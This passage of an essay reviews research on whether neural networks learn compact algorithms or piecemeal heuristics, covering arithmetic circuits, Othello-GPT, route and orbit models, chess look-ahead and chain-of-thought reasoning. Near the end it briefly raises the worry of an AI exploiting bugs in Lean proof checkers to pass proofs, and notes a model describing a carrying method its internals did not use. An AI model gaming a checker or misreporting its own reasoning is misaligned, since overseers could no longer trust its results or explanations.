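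*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests something similar. It found that models have separate circuits for different digits of the answer, and that some neurons in these circuits look like the known heuristics. For example, one neuron in the units circuit responds to even results. Based on a small exploratory analysis, the paper proposes that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit circuits "rather than an alternative to them". Feucht and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they first identified neurons by their effect on the sum, then found that each one responds with a certain period and writes to the circle with that period.

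The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues can't show whether a model adds on circles or uses a collection of unrelated rules. Even if it adds on circles, the neurons most active for a sum contribute most to its answer, so removing them will damage that sum more than most others. Changing the circles is a better test, because if the model used unrelated rules, we would have no reason to expect that setting a few angles would produce the matching answer in four different tasks.

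The match is incomplete. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 can't get that pattern from a single circle with a period of 100 or less, because the pattern would repeat within 100 numbers. It must also use the number's size or a much longer period. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as one part of a wider set of heuristics, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that some neurons in Llama have patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

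The helix also does not yet provide a very short description of the neurons. For the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the input signals with values from a formula. This preserved about 75 per cent of the performance achieved with the real signals. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in total. Feucht and colleagues needed only 28 neurons because they looked at the layer where Llama computes the sum and left out the many neurons that later turn the sum into scores for possible answers.

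These models seem to add small numbers using a compact procedure that many individually fallible neurons carry out. The evidence for such a procedure is weaker for other operations. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix on dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, and in both cases it captured less of what GPT-J used than nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method. The addition procedure also has a limited range. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so its method for two-digit numbers may not work on longer ones, whereas column addition works for any length.

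### Numbers in words and with units

A person who can add 44 and 22 can also add "forty-four" and "twenty-two". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of 13 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model saw one worked example and then answered 2,000 addition and subtraction problems with two or three numbers. For each format, the researchers also identified the 1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answers, and measured how much these overlapped with the neurons identified for digits.

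| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of neurons that the two sets share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in each set also belong to the other. Models whose circuits overlapped more also tended to do better in English and Spanish. On individual problems, a model almost always gave a wrong answer when it hardly used its circuit for digits, but it could still be wrong when it did use it.

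These failures suggest that the models have no general method of addition that works on every number they read, but they may still have one for digits. The difficulty may lie in converting words into numbers. "August" is a single word that stands for 8, while a model has to put "forty-four" together from several parts before it can add. Llama had a similar difficulty when it could compute 30 but then failed to find the month. De Varda and colleagues didn't work out what their circuits compute, so their results don't show whether the models fail to convert the words or to add the numbers.

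Units of measurement give clearer evidence of heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* asks models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. An exact method could compare the numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the sizes of the units, s₁ and s₂, and add the two differences:

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

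The first quantity is larger if the total is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, for a total of −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the total was far from zero and much worse when it was close to zero.

When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the correct total of the differences in number and unit explained only 2 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer. The exact sizes of the two differences, weighted separately, explained 6 per cent. Which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76 per cent. In these close cases, the model seems to rely on two crude comparisons that often favour opposite answers.

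The researchers also changed the model's internal activity, and could control its answers better by changing the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than by changing two lengths converted to the same unit. We can tell from this which comparisons the model makes, but not how precisely it makes them, because adding the two exact differences would also give the right answer every time.

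## Do networks trained on games, routes and orbits learn the underlying rules?

Some researchers train a network only on data from one small world, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system. They know the rules of that world completely, so they can check what the network learned against them. Most look for a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produces the data.

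The term "world model" covers three separate claims. The first is that a network represents the state of its world, such as which discs lie on a board, the second is that it uses compact rules, and the third is that its knowledge transfers to new tasks in the same world. The second claim matters most for the short-program hypothesis, but is also the hardest to test.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

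In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. A move can therefore change distant squares, and a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on such lists. Each of the 60 squares on which players can move had its own token, and nothing in the input indicated that the game has a board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. The researchers then trained another copy without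 any game that opened on one particular square, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Next, they trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, against 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activity until the probe's output changed for one square. The network's predictions of legal moves on the altered board then had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

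Linear probes did badly at reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations when they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead trained them to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right, and adding a single direction to the residual stream was enough to change a disc's owner in the model's representation of the board. Storing the board this way suits the task because the same rules for legal moves then work for both players.

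*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. Together these experiments are strong evidence that such networks represent the state of the game, and the edits show that Othello-GPT uses this representation. But being able to read the board from a network doesn't show how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board.

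### A thousand patterns

In 2024, researchers examined the internals of Othello-GPT. Their best guess was that it works out the state of the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is that if someone has played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

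The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if some straight line from the empty square contains one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. A corner has 18 such patterns, six in each of three directions, and the whole board has 1,036. The researchers looked for neurons that detect these patterns. A neuron could cover several patterns, as long as they all made the same move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which equals 1 only if the neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present. In three of the later layers alone, 75.2 per cent of the patterns had a matching neuron with an F1 above 0.99.

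Switching off one of these neurons typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points. In the final layer, similar neurons instead lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the training games were random and the network had to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far, which is a useful heuristic because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves.

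Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves before the layer where its internal board was fully correct. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so the network may be able to find the legal moves without working out the whole board. But editing the internal board changed the network's predictions even late in the game, which suggests that it uses more than one method at once.

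The network occasionally makes an illegal move, which an ordinary Othello program never does. We'd expect such errors from rules that miss a few rare positions, although the researchers hadn't yet checked which positions caused the errors. They also couldn't rule out that the network has a compact algorithm alongside its local rules.

Readers of their findings replied that eight layers leave little room for such an algorithm. The obvious program replays the game one move at a time, because the discs that a move flips depend on who owned them before, which depends on earlier flips. That can take 60 sequential steps, far more than eight layers allow. The network also can't update the finished board from the previous move, because that board appears only in a late layer, and the layers that compute the next board come earlier. The network has to work from partly complete boards, and rules that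 are probably right are a natural way to do so. One commenter had tried to design the best method for a network of this shape and had also ended up with something like a bag of heuristics.

Othello-GPT is therefore weak evidence that gradient descent learns heuristics even when an algorithm is available, since there may have been no better method that the network could learn. A few lines of code could also list all 1,036 patterns, so the neurons that check them in parallel might still have a short description.

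### Directions without a map

A network can make legal moves without having learned much about the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

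They therefore designed two tests that use longer continuations. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies which continuations are possible after only one of them.

The researchers applied these tests to routes through Manhattan based on records of taxi rides. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained some transformers on the shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. Both kinds almost always chose a legal next turn, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. A probe could identify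 the current intersection from that network's activity in 91 per cent of cases.

They then forced detours on the networks by giving each turn a network chose a fixed chance of being replaced with a random legal one. The table compares the results with those from the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on championship games and the other on random games.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks | Championship Othello | Random Othello |
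|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, recall (perfect = 1) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid sequences, no detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid sequences, 1% chance of a detour per step | 69% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| Valid sequences, 10% chance per step | 8% | 100% | 5% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data were about 40 steps long on average. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, about a third of such routes would include at least one detour. In fact, 31 per cent of the network's routes failed, so a single detour seems usually to have been enough to make a route fail.

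Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes. Even the map from the random-walk network had streets that pointed the wrong way and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's mistakes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Random mistakes alone therefore don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

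The tests are rather hard on the shortest-route network. Its training data contained no drivers recovering from wrong turns, so learning what to do after one would have done little to improve its predictions. The tests also count a turn as ruled out if the network gives it a probability below 1 per cent, but a good predictor of efficient routes should give wasteful turns a very low probability. This objection doesn't apply to the random-walk network, which still failed half of the compression tests.

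The Othello network trained on random games passed almost perfectly, even though its neurons appear to check local patterns. This complicates the usual reading of these failures, since a large collection of local rules can evidently be coherent enough to survive detours. The training data seems to matter more, since both networks trained on purposeful behaviour did badly and both trained on random behaviour did much better. The random data sets were also far larger, though, so their variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

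### Orbits and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained this with a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

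The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict forces. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true state of each system.

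Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test that doesn't depend on force, which they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, velocities and positions, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states, but often they didn't. The researchers conclude that the network had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

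*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) raises the main objection, which is that the original network learned only roughly which coordinates were neighbours. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and began training with no information about which tokens were close together. After training, the best linear match between its token representations and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud. A network needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on them.

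They then trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two, probes read the force better than the shape, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, which are all that a calculation from Newton's law needs. The networks given more past positions made better predictions.

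An ellipse is also a compact rule, and for a single planet around a fixed sun it is exact. A network can fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different short rule that predicts its data just as well. The absence of Newtonian mechanics is therefore weaker evidence that a network learned heuristics. This doesn't support the claim about transfer, since the shape of an orbit alone doesn't determine the force on a planet. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They didn't edit their networks' internal representations of force to see whether the predictions changed, and they didn't repeat the transfer tests.

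Another difficulty is that Newton's formula requires a planet's mass, which a network can't learn from positions alone because it hardly affects the planet's orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a wrong formula.

A smaller version of the experiment tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still have failed to connect it to the task.

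The same paper found mixed evidence of transfer in Othello. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves did no better than one that started from random weights. The pretrained networks tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves, which their original task didn't require them to tell apart. But the transformers were also given much more training on a new question, which player has more discs. The pretrained one was then right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that started from random weights, so learning to predict moves had taught it something about the board that it could use on another task.

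### Looking ahead in chess

The clearest sign of a step-by-step procedure comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and proposes a move in a single pass.

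The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't, since simple heuristics would probably fail on them. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed but the weaker version was hardly affected. They then ran Leela on the original board and patched in its activity from the altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square of the player's second move, h4 in this example, reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88 in one of the later layers, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square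 and the one the first move leads to, the most important other square had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention unit that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5. A probe could predict the player's later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

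This is good evidence that a network can learn part of an algorithm where researchers had expected it might rely only on heuristics. The evidence covers short look-ahead in selected puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Leela's training also encouraged look-ahead unusually strongly, because its target was the set of moves that the search program had explored most, whereas a language model is trained to predict whatever people wrote.

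Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off which move Leela would choose after each layer and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the right move but the final output didn't. The signs of look-ahead were all present in these puzzles too. In 87 per cent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from a preference for safe play, it solved 72 per cent of them. Leela seems to add the result of its look-ahead to those of ordinary heuristics, such as "keep the king safe", which sometimes outweigh it.

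### Sequences with a hidden state

Othello-GPT and Leela each learned one game, but *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary language models on hidden Markov models that they had to work out from the prompt. An example is a machine that switches at random between four settings, each of which prints some letters more often than others. An observer sees the letters but not the settings.

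The best possible predictor knows the machine's probabilities and keeps a belief about its current setting. After each letter, it updates the belief in every setting j:

new belief in j ∝ P(letter | j) × sum over i of [old belief in i × P(switch from i to j)]

The researchers gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and no extra training, sequences from 75 such machines. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of the ideal predictor. The researchers also compared the models with several known algorithms, but no algorithm matched the models' predictions for every machine and sequence length.

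They then examined the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B. They could use a probe to read the ideal predictor's belief about the hidden setting from this activity, and changing the activity could shift the model's predictions as expected. They also changed the activity to match the intermediate results of other algorithms. The most effective across different machines was what they call a soft n-gram, which predicts the next letter from a weighted combination of the last few letters and learns the weights from the sequence so far.

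When the machine changed its setting slowly and the letters were unreliable clues to it, a probe could still read from the model's activity what a rule using only the last letter would predict. Changing that prediction in the activity had almost no effect on the output. The same intervention worked well when the last letter was almost enough to identify the setting. The model appears to use this simpler rule only where it is good enough.

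Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the ideal update from a limited window of recent letters rather than carrying it out. This approximation, a soft n-gram, isn't the true rule behind the data, but it is short and the same few steps work for machines the model has never seen, so it doesn't look much like a vast collection of narrow heuristics. The identification of this algorithm is tentative because all the candidates approximate the same ideal and so produce similar intermediate results, and because the detailed tests of internal activity centred on one small model.

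### The dispute over world models

Melanie Mitchell reads the Othello and taxi results as signs that networks use heuristics where people would use a world model. She suggests that limits on human memory and energy push people towards abstract models, while a network with millions of parameters can store thousands of separate rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more critical, arguing that language models have no stable record of the world that they can consult and update. He gives the example of chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves.

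Li and colleagues and Yuan and Søgaard, by contrast, infer that the network has a world model because the board can be found inside it. The two sides mostly rely on evidence for different claims. The probes and edits in Othello-GPT test whether a network represents the state, and the discovery of local rules doesn't contradict their results. Mitchell's argument is about compactness. The dissection of Othello-GPT supports it, though the network's shortage of layers weakens that support, while Leela's look-ahead and the soft n-gram are evidence against it. Marcus's complaint is largely about whether networks can use a world model reliably in new situations, and the detours and the force predictions are the most relevant tests of that.

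Some of the disagreement is about what counts as learning the rules. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues count a network as having recovered its world if it allows exactly the sequences that the world allows. Othello-GPT comes very close to this on random games, however its neurons compute the moves. Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which is that the network must learn the simple mechanism that generates the data. Even a network that fits perfect ellipses doesn't meet it.

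Most human text is more like championship games and shortest routes than random walks, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what would be pointless or mistaken. If the pattern in the table carries over to language models, their knowledge of a subject should be least coherent in situations that competent people rarely get into. However, the internet also contains many mistakes, corrections and beginners' questions, which give models plenty of examples of such situations.

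## Does written reasoning go beyond heuristics?

Othello-GPT, Leela and the open models that added small numbers all had to answer in a single pass, without writing anything down. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the leading models have written a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that they read back before answering. Much of the behavioural evidence for heuristics comes from models that did little or none of this, so it matters when each experiment was run.

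### Common answers and rare ones

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Tom McCoy and colleagues argued that we can predict a language model's weaknesses from its training task, its training text and its design. A network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet by the same number of places. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was unlikely.

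Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. For two possible answers A and B,

odds of A against B = (fit of A to the cipher / fit of B) × (likelihood of A as text / likelihood of B)

Suppose the right word is "shard", and by the model's rough reading it fits the letters 20 times better than "share". If "share" is 100 times more likely in that sentence, the model will give "share" five times the probability of "shard". An exact decoder would rule out "share", however likely it was in the sentence, because one letter is wrong.

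The unreliable part of GPT-4's decoding could have been a set of heuristics or an algorithm that the network carried out with errors. People also guess likely words when they read bad handwriting. McCoy and colleagues thought it remarkable that a next-word predictor could decode such messages at all.

In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1. Its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It improved most on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Heuristics tuned to the usual version should fail on the unusual one, so the improvement is some evidence of a more general procedure. Today's leading models can write and run a few lines of code that decode any of the enciphered messages, so the cipher test no longer reveals much about them.

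### Fragments of a multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Nouha Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on tasks with many steps. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, but only 4 per cent with four-digit numbers. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on multiplication. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. The researchers drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows linking each intermediate result to the earlier results it depends on. More fragments of the graph had appeared in the training data when GPT-3 was right than when it was wrong.

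Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments from their training data instead of applying a systematic method. Their results are good evidence about how those models multiplied, but harder problems also contain rarer fragments, which could explain part of the pattern.

The result turned out to be a poor forecast of what later models could do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that people were mocking leading models for exactly this failure a few years ago, and describes the current ones as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

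### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) compared reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. It tested them on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds solved nothing.

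One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A very short program solves it. To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 onto it. The solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models failed on tall towers even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

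Alex Lawsen soon published a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the longest solutions were too long for the models to write out. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead, models succeeded on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that they had reportedly failed. The reply questions whether such evaluations can distinguish an inability to reason from an inability to write out a long answer.

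Even where the answer fits, a complete list of moves is a poor test of whether a model knows the algorithm. Suppose a model follows the right procedure but slips once in every 1,000 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The collapse would look the same if the model had no algorithm. Its ability to write the program doesn't settle the question either, because many textbooks contain the solution to the Tower of Hanoi. A better clue is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The Apple researchers suspected that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare online. If so, the model depended heavily on familiar examples. The leading models no longer fail on unfamiliar puzzles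 in this way, as their scores on the games described below show.

### Breaking one rule and keeping another

With a large model, it's hard to be sure that a test problem resembles nothing in the training text. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial languages defined by two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The researchers gave the networks prompts such as "bbaab", which already breaks the second rule and so could never occur in training. The networks could still satisfy the first rule by adding one "a".

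The table shows how often three kinds of network followed the unbroken rule when completing such prompts. A Mamba network keeps a running summary of its input instead of using attention.

| Language | Rule still possible to keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
| b's before a's, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
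| a's before b's, equal numbers | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| a's, then b's, then c's, equal numbers | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Two kinds of bracket, properly nested | Square brackets match | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| Two kinds of bracket, paired in any order | Square brackets match | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

The transformer did well on brackets and better than the others at keeping equal numbers, but it failed on both languages that require an even number of a's. This is parity again, which is hard for transformers to learn. The transformer's loss on the first language was 0.277, almost the same as the LSTM's 0.276, yet it often broke the even-number rule on ordinary strings too. Networks with nearly equal losses can evidently have learned different rules.

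On prompts like these, the training data can't determine the right answer. Mészáros and colleagues adapt Solomonoff's mixture to such cases:

probability of the next symbol = sum over programs of [weight after training × that program's prediction for the prompt]

As in the original mixture, shorter programs start with more weight, and training shifts weight to the programs that predicted the data well. Suppose one program always evens up the letters, and another does the same except that it writes b forever once an a follows a b. Both fit every training string, so more of the same data can't separate them. If the exception takes 20 more bits to state, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's weight. Sterkenburg's point that almost any starting weights would do applies to data from the same source as the training strings, but these two programs differ only on other strings,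 where the preference for short programs decides the prediction.

During training on the first language with equal numbers, the transformer learned the order of the letters before it learned to match their numbers. The researchers argue that order is the simpler rule. The transformer's later success with "bbaab" shows that it could apply one rule without the other. But two separate heuristics, one for order and one for counts, could also produce this behavior, so the experiment is better evidence about whether the rules can be separated than about how the network computes them.

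### A loop and a memory

A model's fixed number of layers limits how much sequential computation it can do in a single pass, and a chain of thought removes that limit. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the first layer of the next pass can use a result from the last layer of the previous pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. The text also serves as memory, because the model can use attention to look up anything it wrote earlier.

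In theory, a language model can run any program by writing out its steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a small table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current state and the symbol under the head determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A language model could imitate this by writing one line per step, with the position, the symbol written and the new state. To read a cell, it would look back to the last line about that position.

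Yurii Rogozhin found a universal Turing machine with 4 states, 6 symbols and only 22 rules. It can run any program placed on its tape. A network that could apply those rules and look things up in its own text would be Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation, given unlimited text.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided their chain of thought can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what they can solve.

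These results describe what some setting of the weights could do, which training may not find. Real models also have a limited context, often about a million tokens, so their memory can fill up. But the results change the argument about heuristics by showing that a small set of narrow rules can amount to a general program once the model can apply them in a loop.

### A long addition, one column at a time

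A model adding 48,597 and 36,825 in a chain of thought can start with the units digit instead of the leftmost digit.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7, 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 9, 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5, 8 | 1 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8, 6 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | 4, 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The model then copies the written digits from bottom to top, which gives 85,422. Each line depends on only two digits and a carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. A table for all of them takes about 860 bits. A table of every sum of two numbers up to 99,999 would have 10 billion entries and take about 176 billion bits.

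The network doesn't need an exact rule for each line either. For the tens column, a heuristic favoring even totals and another favoring totals from 11 to 13 would together be enough to single out 12.

Writing the result down also removes small errors. Suppose the model gives the right digit a probability of 60 per cent and the software always picks the most likely token. The next step then starts from exactly the right digit. Digital electronics similarly turn each slightly wrong voltage back into a 0 or a 1. The model will add correctly at any length that fits in its context if it always finds the next column and gives the right digit the highest score in each of the 200 cases. If the software instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the right digit has to score much further above the others.

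A single bad case would produce a recognisable pattern of errors. If the model always got 8 + 6 + 1 wrong, where the 1 is a carry, it would fail about 2 per cent of random five-digit sums and more than 99 per cent of thousand-digit sums. All the mistakes would begin in a column with that combination.

The model also has to use what it writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, but its internal features showed that it had added by a different method. To test whether a model uses its written steps, we can change the carry in the first line of the table to 0 and let the model continue. If it uses the written carry, it should now write 1 in the tens column and end with 85,412.

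### Training on checked answers

Next-token prediction teaches a model to imitate text, and most text leaves out the working. Reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts instead. The model writes many chains of thought for the same problem, and a program checks the final answers. In its simplest form, training then changes each weight w in the direction

(R − average R) × ∂ log P(chain) / ∂w

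where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P(chain) is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. If two attempts in ten succeed, each successful chain gets a push of +0.8 and each failed one a push of −0.2. Steps that tend to lead to right answers become more likely, even if no human text contains them. These can include general habits, such as trying a second method or going back to look for a mistake.

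The reward depends only on the outcome, so it strengthens a heuristic that happens to give the right answer as much as a sound algorithm. But such a heuristic is less likely to keep succeeding across thousands of varied problems, so training favours methods that work in general. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. It gets no partial credit, which is also why parity is hard for gradient descent.

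A checker helps even more if it can test single steps while the model works, because a model that makes frequent mistakes can then produce a very long argument without any. A model that gets 99 per cent of its steps right would almost never complete a chain of 10,000 steps without an error. But if a program rejects each wrong step at once and the model tries again, the model will finish after attempting about 10,100 steps. The model can also try ideas that will probably fail. An idea that works once in 1,000 tries will almost certainly work at least once in 5,000, and the checker will detect the success.

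However, the checker has to be sound, because a search for anything it accepts will also find wrong answers that it accepts. In *Riemann con leche*, the programmer Breitner (2026) describes this worry about Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in the programs that check Lean proofs. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen one do so without being asked. The Lean community responded with more independent checkers, and Breitner wrote one with a formal proof of its correctness.

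### Proofs of open problems

The strongest results of 2026 come from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of 1/2. These zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean.

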